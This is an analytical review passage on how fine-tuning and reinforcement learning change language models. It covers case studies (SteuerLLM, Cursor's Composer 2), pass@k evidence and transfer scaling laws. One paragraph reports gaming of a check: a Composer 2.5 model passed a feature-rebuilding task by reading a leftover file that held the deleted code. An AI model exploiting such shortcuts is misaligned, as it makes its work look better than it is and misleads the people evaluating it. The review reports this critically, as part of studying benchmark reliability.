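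Some companies now sell general-purpose classifiers that can handle many tasks without fine-tuning. Among the off-the-shelf models in Airbnb's test that could answer in under 100 milliseconds, one of these classifiers, Jev, was the most accurate, but the fine-tuned model was more accurate still. Raschka (2026) had predicted in *Language Models for Text Classification* that Jev probably wouldn't beat a special-purpose classifier on a narrow, well-defined problem.

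### An exam on public law

German tax law is public and much broader than one company's pricing policy. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built a test from 115 questions from a German university's tax-law exams. GPT-4o marked the answers against the examiners' lists of expected legal points and gave partial credit. Human markers often disagreed about individual points, but GPT-4o's marks followed their averages fairly closely.

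SteuerLLM started from Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Wind and colleagues froze its existing layers and added eight new ones, bringing the total to 28 billion parameters. They trained the new layers, along with the parts that convert tokens to numbers and back, on 6.3 billion tokens of German text and then on about 1.5 million tax questions with answers. If those question-answer pairs averaged 500 tokens, training used about 7 billion tokens in total, or about 1% of a 700-billion-token pretraining run.

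SteuerLLM's synthetic training questions were generated from about 1,800 real exam questions from the same university. A program searched the web for relevant legal material, and a larger Mistral model used it to answer each question and write three more. So SteuerLLM's training was partly distillation from a stronger model. Unlike the other models, SteuerLLM was also trained on questions derived from the university's own exams.

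SteuerLLM scored 28% on the exam questions, against 20% for the released version of Mistral Small. It also beat Qwen2.5-72B (19%), GPT-4o-mini (22%) and Gemma 3 27B (23%). But DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 39%. Students averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the subject.

The SteuerLLM paper (Wind et al.) overstates its case when it concludes that training data and architecture matter more than size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the score rose from 5% for the smallest model to 19% for the largest, and the biggest model in the study came first. SteuerLLM did beat general models up to 2.6 times its size, but the comparison models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how it would compare with the general models of late 2026.

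Most of the clear improvement was in corporate tax, where the score rose from 18% to 38%, level with DeepSeek-R1. In income tax, which had only four questions, SteuerLLM scored 24% and its base model 26%. These subject scores are a rough guide because they don't add up to the reported totals.

Some of the training data was private, so Wind and colleagues also trained a version on the public data alone. This public version scored 23%, about the same as Gemma 3 27B. They argue that most of the gain came from the public data, and in corporate tax the public version did just as well as the full one. But in total points, SteuerLLM gained 82 over Mistral Small, while the public version gained only 29. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance (p = 0.19), so it is unclear how much the private data helped.

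None of the models could look up the law during the test. Access to the relevant statutes might have narrowed SteuerLLM's lead, as access to research summaries seemed to do for medical models.

### A coding model that took more compute than its base

Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, shows a much larger gain than SteuerLLM. Its base, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. Cursor first continued pretraining the base model, mostly on code, and finished that phase with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then applied large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted software tasks in a close copy of the environment that Cursor's customers use and was rewarded for code that was correct, concise and well written. When a task became too long for the model's context window, the model wrote a summary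 and continued from there. The final reward also applied to these summaries, so the model learned what to keep in them.

Cursor tested whether the first phase helped the second in a smaller experiment on a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters. It gave copies of the model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code in the first phase earned higher rewards in the second.

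Cursor tested Composer 2 on three sets of tasks. CursorBench comes from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Its short, vague requests typically require changing 181 lines of code. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of public bug reports that need much smaller fixes, and Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4, run by Cursor |
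|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

Composer 2 beat its base model, Kimi, by 25.3 points on CursorBench and by 8.6 points on the public bug reports when Cursor ran both models. Compared with the score that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had reported, the gain on the bug reports was 0.7 points. Kimi scored 7.9 points lower with Cursor's tools and prompts than in Moonshot's own test, while Cursor had trained Composer 2 with those tools. So familiarity with the tools may explain much of the 8.6 points and probably explains some of the gain on CursorBench.

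Composer 2 scored below GPT-5.4 on all three tests, even though Cursor marked GPT-5.4 as failing five Terminal-Bench tasks that OpenAI's safety filters had refused. But Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench, by 61.3 to 58.2, and was much cheaper to use than either model.

Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi. After a developer found the name in Cursor's network traffic, Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, put Kimi's share of Composer 2's total training compute at roughly 25% (VentureBeat; eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot also described Cursor's reinforcement learning as "high-compute" in a public statement quoted by Willison (2026).

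If a quarter of Composer 2's total compute came from the base, Cursor used about three times as much compute to adapt Kimi as Moonshot had used to make it. That is 300 times the 1% limit for a small fine-tune, and nine times the one-third share at which EU guidance starts treating a downstream modifier as the provider of a new model. So Composer 2 shows that a company without its own base model can get close to the best coding models through heavy post-training, but it doesn't show what a small fine-tune could achieve. The early training may have improved the model most per unit of compute, because Cursor found that prediction error on its own code fell by roughly equal amounts each time the compute doubled. However, the published scores for Composer 2 cover only the finished model.

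Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same version of Kimi as Composer 2 but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and Cursor's share of the total compute rose from about three quarters to 85%. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7% to 79.8%, according to The Decoder. Heavy training therefore still helped on the test where Composer 2 had gained least.

### Do the same conditions explain all four cases?

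Fine-tuning may help most when the task is narrow, public text doesn't show what counts as a good answer, and the developer has many correct examples or an automatic way to check answers.

Bridgewater's document sorter is a good example. Its tasks are narrow, and nobody outside the firm could know exactly which articles its investors find interesting. The general models presumably already understood what a stock-market listing was. Fine-tuning taught Qwen how one group of people wanted it to use that knowledge, so the result is weak evidence that a small fine-tune can teach a model much about finance.

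Airbnb's task is also narrow and had many examples, but the company publishes its policy, and a long prompt could convey most of what the large models were missing. The fine-tuned model ended up level with them. This fits the idea that a lasting lead in accuracy depends on a standard that is hard to put into words. But Airbnb tested newer general models than Bridgewater did, which could also explain why the general models caught up.

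SteuerLLM was trained on more than a million examples, but they covered a broad subject with public rules. It scored eight points higher than its base model and was still well behind the best general model. A large training set doesn't seem to be enough by itself to beat much larger general models. The medical models are consistent with this, since they also covered a broad field with widely available textbooks and papers.

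Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, Cursor's private test, where success depends on guessing what an engineer meant by a vague request, and least on public bug reports. This fits the explanation, but Kimi, the base model, also had much more room to improve on CursorBench. And because Composer 2's training was so large, we can't tell from its results whether the three conditions are enough for a small fine-tune.

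A later Bridgewater project is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The firm fine-tuned an open-weight model to turn questions in ordinary language into database queries, a task that already had a public test called BIRD. On a version of the test that experts had checked, the model scored 88.55% and beat both GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. The standard for a correct query is public, so a large gain can't depend on having a private one. Bridgewater attributes the result to better training labels, because errors in the standard labels had limited earlier models. The second condition should probably be widened to include tasks where the standard is public but correct examples are scarce.

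Automatic checks have a weakness too, because a model can learn to pass them without doing the work they are meant to measure. In one of Composer 2.5's feature-rebuilding tasks, the model found a leftover file that still recorded part of the deleted code and used it to work out the missing piece. If a benchmark allows the same shortcuts, they can make the gain look larger than it is.

A developer who can reliably check a model's answers may not need to fine-tune. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) adapted each model's instructions based on which attempts at a banking test had succeeded or failed. One version also sent difficult cases to a larger model. The result matched a leading model at 7% of the running cost, not counting developers' time. At Bridgewater, however, automatic prompt improvement did not improve on the prompts experts had written. A fair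 test of fine-tuning should therefore compare it with a prompt improved using the same examples and checks.

These cases can't settle whether the explanation is right, because they are the successes that suggested it, and companies have little reason to publish fine-tunes that failed. The strongest evidence against it would be a small fine-tune that clearly beat current, well-prompted general models across a broad field with plenty of good public material, such as medicine. It would also count against the explanation if small fine-tunes repeatedly failed to improve on their base models at narrow tasks with private standards and thousands of reliable labels. Bridgewater could run a more direct test by asking its investors to write down their reasons for every disputed label and giving those notes to a general model. If the model then matched the fine-tuned one, the missing judgment could have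 been put in a prompt.

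## Does fine-tuning add ability or bring out what the base model already had?

Bridgewater's fine-tune seems to have taught Qwen how one group of investors wanted it to use knowledge it already had. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly works this way even in mathematics and programming. Others have found models that, after training, solve problems they had never solved before. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable and can sometimes combine them into new ones. It is probably a poor way to teach facts, which are often what a model lacks in a specialised field.

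### Many attempts at the same problem

Both sides rely heavily on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score on a test is the average over all the problems. Researchers have to estimate this from a limited number of attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and gets c of them right, the standard estimate is

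pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, for example, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 78%. This is a steadier estimate than making just five attempts and checking whether any succeeded.

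The choice of k, the number of attempts a model gets at each problem, can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a fine-tuned model succeeds on 90% of its attempts at half the problems on a test and never solves the rest. Its base model can solve 80% of the problems, but succeeds on only 5% of its attempts at each. With one attempt per problem, the fine-tuned model scores about 45% and the base model 4%. With 100 attempts, the fine-tuned model scores about 50% and the base model about 80%.

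| Attempts per problem (k) | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 4% |
| 10 | 50% | 32% |
| 20 | 50% | 51% |
| 256 | 50% | 80% |

In this invented case, the fine-tuned model scores eleven times as high as the base model when each gets one attempt per problem. But on at least 30% of the problems, the base model sometimes finds the answer and the fine-tuned model never does. Training made the model far more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

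### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and raw pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The tests ranged from grade-school arithmetic to hard competitions, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They also tested programming models and a model that reads images, but the baselines for those had already had some post-training.

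The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead by 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

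Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also measured, for only two problems, how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these resembled the solutions the base model was already most likely to write.

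They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came early in training. Most of the loss in pass@256 came later, with a drop of only 0.8 points by step 150. On an easier test, models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms scored slightly above the base model at k = 256. The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is therefore too strong for short training runs.

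By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from the written solutions of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its own base model at every k. This makes sense because distillation can teach a model methods it would never have found by itself, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model itself generates.

### Why the range shrinks

During reinforcement learning, the model typically makes about eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost exactly 100%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that more training on such a problem can't help the model solve it within 256 attempts. But the training still shifts probability towards the solutions the model already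 favours, and rarer solutions can disappear.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained for mathematics, was fine-tuned on about 7,500 problems. On two hard test sets, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. This was a small fine-tune: the whole run produced at most about 3.5 billion tokens of answers and used less than half a percent of the compute for even a one-trillion-token pretraining run.

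Other work supports this view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solved only occasionally. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses an idealised mathematical model of training to argue that every gain at k = 1 comes with a loss at large k.

However, pass@256 can fall even when the model has learned something new, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others.

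### Do any new problems become solvable?

Chen and colleagues followed 976 test problems through training to separate gains from losses. The base model failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of these at least once. By the end it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 problems that the base model could solve.

Many of these gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 256, so a problem can look impossible in one test and solvable in the next with no change in the model. Chen and colleagues calculated that going from no successes to one is no better evidence of improvement than a coin toss. Going from none to five would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 problems gained by the end had five or more successes, and a few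 such results could be chance in a test of hundreds of problems. The losses are more convincing, because 32 of the lost problems had at least five successes before training.

Training only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard tests. A refined version, which gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. But the difference was 0.4 points or less on three tests, and the 10-point gain on the fourth came from three more problems out of 30. This is good evidence that careful training can avoid losses in pass@256, but much weaker evidence that it extends what the model can do.

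Longer training may also add ability. *ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), this effect was largest where the starting model was weak. That may be why *ProRL* reported gains rather than the losses described above, since a model that rarely solves a kind of problem has little ability to lose and more room to improve.

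*AuXSpec* reports one of the clearest gains. Its model writes formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must do. The starting model had already received supervised fine-tuning for the task, and reinforcement learning raised the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) from 85.7% to 96.3%. Of about 300 problems, 33 were solved only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The starting model's score was still rising with more attempts, but at 256 attempts it remained below the trained model's score at eight.

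Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was a raw model, and most of the others were released versions. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times to find the edge of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, and finished with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

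Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had never solved, and failed on only 38 that the starting models could solve. This is a far better balance of gains to losses than Chen and colleagues saw.

But using the teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues found can extend a model's range. Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the starting models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their results how much the solutions contributed. Their baselines also look too low. On a standard mathematics test, they report a pass@1 of 17.7% for raw Qwen2.5-7B, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. On the same test, they report 15.2% for a DeepSeek model built for reasoning. A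 tight limit on answer length or strict marking could produce such scores, in which case some of the apparent new ability might be better formatting or shorter answers.

### Building new skills from old ones

A more promising argument for new ability starts from the fact that small improvements multiply in a long chain of reasoning. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability

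0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about once in 400 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the probability becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so the model succeeds about once in six attempts. Each step has become 2.3 times as reliable, and the whole solution 69 times as likely.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four invented systems of algebra, which the models could not have memorised from the web. One system adds letters as numbers, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The team trained released models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

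Before training, the models had failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged about 60%. Success on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates for its steps. Llama and Gemma got worse at some single operations they had done well, so this kind of training can also improve one ability while weakening another.

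This result partly reconciles the two views. Training strengthened steps that the models could already do, as the elicitation view predicts, but it also made complete solutions common where they had been too rare to observe. Whether that counts as new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If it succeeds on average once in 400 attempts, it would have a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a more than 90% chance within 1,000.

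Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further by looking for steps that the base model didn't take. They trained a small model from scratch on a game of rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right single letter in at most 256 tokens. The harder strings needed more basic moves than would fit within that limit.

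On the two hardest problem groups, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It did so by merging moves, for example turning "bae" straight into "a". It had never seen these merged moves in pretraining, and by the end of training it was reusing them regularly.

Pretraining mattered a great deal. When it contained plenty of shortening moves but rarely several in a row, reinforcement learning didn't reliably produce merged moves. The model seems to have needed experience with sequences of moves before it could learn to merge them.

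They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to remove one component at a time, then applied reinforcement learning. On four groups of 40 problems too long for the basic method, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. On seven of the nine circuits where the researchers checked, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that no one had shown it and training had never required.

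These results are the strongest evidence of new ability, but the base model failed partly because of the token limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved many of the same problems slowly. Reinforcement learning taught the model a new procedure, which mainly let it do familiar work in fewer steps.

### Evidence that training follows a straight line

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, offer a different kind of support for the elicitation view. They saved copies of models during reinforcement learning and checked whether each parameter changed at a steady rate, using R², which is 1 if the changes fall on a straight line. The median R² was above 0.7 in all 12 of the reinforcement learning runs they list, compared with about 0.4 for a supervised fine-tuning run. The probabilities of individual tokens also changed steadily.

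This regularity is strong enough to predict later training. Wang, Liu and colleagues alternated 20 real training steps with a jump of 100 steps along the same line, and in 180 real steps they reached the competition score that took ordinary training 1,100. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies patterns from early in training and doesn't keep searching for new ones.

That conclusion is plausible, and it fits the finding that most of the gain in pass@1 comes early. But it doesn't rule out new ability. They tracked token probabilities on solutions the base model had written, so this measurement couldn't detect a kind of solution it never wrote. Steady change can also have sudden effects, because gradual improvement in each of five steps is enough to make an almost impossible problem solvable. Their experiments stopped at 32 billion parameters, and they note that the pattern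 might not hold if training runs much longer or the mix of problems changes partway through.

### Who can use one success in 256?

Pass@k at large k measures what a model could produce, which may differ greatly from what a user can get from it. In the invented example above, a user who can recognise a correct answer gets a solution to 80% of the problems from the base model, while one who has to trust the first answer gets a solution to only 4%. For the second user, fine-tuning adds a great deal, even if it only brings out existing ability. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of reasoning, not practical usefulness.

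Correct answers are easy to recognise in some fields. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker can often see whether an exploit worked, so making many attempts may be realistic in cybersecurity. Checking is harder in medicine and chemistry, because a doctor can't test 256 diagnoses on a patient and a chemist may need days to check one procedure.

Pass@k is also uninformative when there are few possible answers. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, random guessing scores 99% at k = 16. In a task like Bridgewater's, which has only three possible labels for a news article, almost any model would label nearly every article correctly at large k. So pass@k can't show whether fine-tuning added ability in many of the medical and financial tests described earlier.

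Large k is still useful to a developer who wants to know what others could bring out of a model, because it can reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss. But it can also miss some, since a model with a 30% success rate on each of five steps would fail all 256 attempts at the whole task more than half the time, even though modest training might make it succeed regularly. Testing the steps separately would reveal that potential much sooner.

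### Facts are different from skills

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a model can often work out an answer from what it already knows. In medicine, law or biology, the model may lack a fact it needs. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, but accept that it may not add new knowledge.

Trial and error is an inefficient way to learn facts. Suppose a model has to give the dose of a drug it has never read about, and 1,000 answers seem equally likely. In eight attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of being right even once, so there will usually be no success to reinforce. Even a success would teach it only that drug's dose, whereas learning a better method for solving one equation helps with other equations too.

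Reinforcement learning can still help if the model has partly learned the fact, or has learned the facts but combines them badly. A model that has learned the symptoms of two diseases might learn to compare them more accurately, as the algebra models learned to complete longer chains. This would improve its diagnoses, and a thorough test of the base model might have found signs of the ability beforehand.

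Other kinds of fine-tuning don't have the same limit, because they bring in information from outside the model. Continued pretraining supplied local facts in the Cantonese project, and distillation can pass on both facts and methods from a teacher. The claim that fine-tuning only brings out what a model already had is therefore reasonable for many short reinforcement learning runs, but not for fine-tuning on new textbooks, private records or a stronger model's answers. In those cases, the gain depends on how much of the material the base model already knew and how much it can learn from a small amount of further training.

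## How does the gain depend on the amount of data, the size of the base model and the field?

Several researchers have fitted formulas that use the amount of fine-tuning data and the size of the base model to predict how well a fine-tuned model will do. In these formulas, each addition of data helps less than the last, and a larger base model usually helps more than extra data. The field matters at least as much. In one set of experiments, gains from the same amount of data differed about twentyfold between kinds of text. Some researchers also express gains as multiples of training compute. One such figure, about fivefold, has reached policymakers, but it is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning adds in any particular field.

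### How much fine-tuning data is pretraining worth?

The formulas are mostly about loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The loss for each token in a test text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and researchers average it over the text. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 50%.

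Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on English text first and then on Python. They measured how much extra Python a from-scratch model would need to match a pretrained model of the same size, and fitted this formula:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the extra Python and D_F is the Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and positions in the text. The fit gives k = 19,000, which sets the scale, and α = 0.18 and β = 0.38, which determine how fast D_T grows with fine-tuning data and model size, respectively.

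In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was pretrained on English and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. A model trained from scratch would have needed about 1,000 times as much Python to match it. The formula gives about 475 times, so it is only a rough guide.

Using ten times more fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by 10^0.18, or about 1.5, while using a model with ten times more parameters multiplies it by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Making the model ten times larger therefore increases D_T roughly as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data.

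Hernandez and colleagues also tried a pretraining mix that was half English and half code in other programming languages. With this mix, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. Pretraining then replaced much more Python data, and a tenfold increase in fine-tuning data raised D_T by only 25%.

The formula measures how much pretraining contributes to a fine-tuned model, so it does not measure the gain from fine-tuning. It also holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plenty of Python data, small models pretrained on English ended up worse than models trained only on Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the earlier training seemed to make the parameters less able to adapt.

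### Ten times more data or a ten times larger model?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, predicted the loss of the fine-tuned model directly. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to translate and to summarise news. Their formula is

L = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

L is the loss after fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict a translator's exact words. A sets the scale of the rest of the loss, and α and β determine how fast that part shrinks as N and D grow. The Python formula uses α and β for different quantities.

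For English–German translation with full fine-tuning, the published constants are A = 120,000, α = 0.52, β = 0.15 and E = 0.75. They give these predictions:

| Base model | Fine-tuning examples | Predicted loss | Part above E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 400,000 | 1.11 | 0.36 |
| 1 billion parameters | 4 million | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| 10 billion parameters | 400,000 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

Using ten times as many examples removes 29% of the avoidable loss (the part above E), while using a model ten times larger removes 70%. To match the larger model with data alone, a developer would need roughly 3,000 times as many examples. The sizes in the table are all within the range that Zhang and colleagues tested, but a 3,000-fold increase in examples is far outside it.

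The ordering is the same on their other tasks, but the differences are smaller. The table gives the share of avoidable loss that each tenfold increase removes under full fine-tuning.

| Task | 10× fine-tuning examples | 10× parameters | 10× pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 29% | 70% | 38% |
| English–Chinese translation | 28% | 54% | 32% |
| News summaries | 18% | 42% | 22% |

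The last column is the least certain because Zhang and colleagues varied the pretraining data by only about threefold, and only for the smallest model. In their experiments, LoRA gained less from extra examples than full fine-tuning did, and raising its rank hardly helped. But they acknowledge that they may not have found the best settings for LoRA, and Thinking Machines later got much better results with it.

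The formula also implies that fine-tuning data adds less to a stronger base model. Using ten times as many examples lowers the predicted loss by 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model but by only 0.03 for the 10-billion-parameter model. The larger model does better overall because it had less left to learn. A small drop in loss can still make a practical difference, so fine-tuning a large model isn't necessarily less useful.

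### The part that general pretraining doesn't remove

Neither formula gives the total gain from fine-tuning, because neither has a sensible value for a model with no fine-tuning at all. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used one that does, adapted from earlier work on images:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the number of fine-tuning data points. A × p^−α is the loss that more pretraining would remove. G is the transfer gap, the part of the loss that would remain after unlimited general pretraining and that only fine-tuning reduces. E is again the unavoidable loss. In the exact version, f + 1 replaces f, so a model with no fine-tuning has a loss of A × p^−α + G + E.

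Barnett took copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them on up to 1,100 data points from five sources. The fitted constants imply the following gains for the fully pretrained model. The losses before fine-tuning are extrapolated because every run used at least ten data points.

| Fine-tuning material | G | Loss before | Loss after 1,000 data points | Gain |
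|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 3.16 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 2.78 | 1.96 | 0.82 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 2.10 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 3.23 | 2.79 | 0.44 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.96 | 1.90 | 0.07 |

The encyclopedia contained biographies of people in a fictional universe, so the model could not have learned about them from general text. Nearly all of the avoidable loss on the encyclopedia was transfer gap. The mathematics papers were new, but the model's pretraining had included many older papers of the same kind, and fine-tuning added almost nothing. Given the margin of error, the transfer gap for mathematics may be zero. This fits the medical results, where more training on PubMed papers did little for models whose pretraining had probably included many of them.

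The emails and the genome complicate this explanation. More training on the Enron emails helped even though the pretraining data had included them, perhaps because they were a tiny part of the original mix. The genome has a small transfer gap although DNA looks nothing like English. Barnett thinks this is because the sequence contains little that such a model can learn, as its high unavoidable loss of 2.68 suggests. A small gap can therefore mean either that the base model has already learned the field or that the data contains little to learn.

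### Do the formulas hold for newer models?

These results are old for this field, and the models were small or lightly trained. Hernandez and colleagues studied transfer only from text to code. Zhang and colleagues used models pretrained on fewer than 300 billion tokens, while current models are pretrained on trillions. Barnett didn't vary model size and only speculates that larger models have smaller transfer gaps.

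Later work supports the general shape of this relationship. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that the drop in loss from fine-tuning follows the formula aT^b + c, where T is the number of pretraining steps and a, b and c are fitted constants. Barnett's formula has the same form when the amount of fine-tuning data is fixed, with c coming from the transfer gap. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared many released models and found that the best scores after post-training rose consistently with the compute used to pretrain the base model. The scores of raw pretrained models were much less regular, and the effect of post-training varied by task. Pretraining compute is therefore a good guide to how well a base model can perform after post-training, and a better one than its raw test scores.

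Shen and colleagues divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning for their chess models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In their larger models, reinforcement learning kept raising the success rate on the first attempt but hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Spending the same compute on more pretraining could raise that chance further.

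### Sounding expert before knowing more

Loss alone doesn't show what a model has learned, because it can fall when the model imitates a field's style as well as when it learns the field's facts. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked the two separately. They continued pretraining eight released Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text each. They saved 18 copies of each model during training and blended each copy's parameters with the original model's to preserve its ability to follow instructions. For the Qwen2.5 models, which were originally pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, the fine-tune took about 0.05% as much compute as the original pretraining.

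They measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice medical questions. For style and general quality, they had GPT-5-mini compare each copy's answers to 216 medical prompts with the original model's answers. They then fitted a curve to each set of scores:

y = y₀ + (A − y₀) × (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here y is the score after x billion tokens, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the score settles, and τ sets how quickly it gets there. The model reaches 90% of its total gain when e^(−x/τ) = 0.1, or x = τ × ln 10.

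Preference scores reached that point after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and factual accuracy after 3.5 billion. GPT-5-mini's ratings for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its ratings for factuality kept rising. The mix of words in the answers, which can be measured without a judge, also settled early, at about 1.9 billion tokens. The models therefore seem to have learned the style of German medical writing before most of the facts, so an evaluator who read the answers without checking the facts could overestimate a briefly trained model.

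The evidence for the difference in timing is only suggestive, and no doctors checked the answers. Only six of the eight models had factual scores that followed the curve closely enough to use, and preference came first in five of them. The median difference was 1.5 billion tokens (95% range −0.3 to 3.9 billion), which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

### Can a small adapted model catch up with a larger one?

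Doll and colleagues also compared each adapted model with the next larger general model in its family, using preference scores from GPT-5-mini, where 0.5 means the two models are equally good. Training raised Qwen2.5 7B's score against the 14-billion-parameter version from 0.26 to 0.46. Qwen2.5 3B's score against the 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.07 to 0.16. Early in training, preference mostly tracked style, so some of these gains probably reflect better German medical prose.

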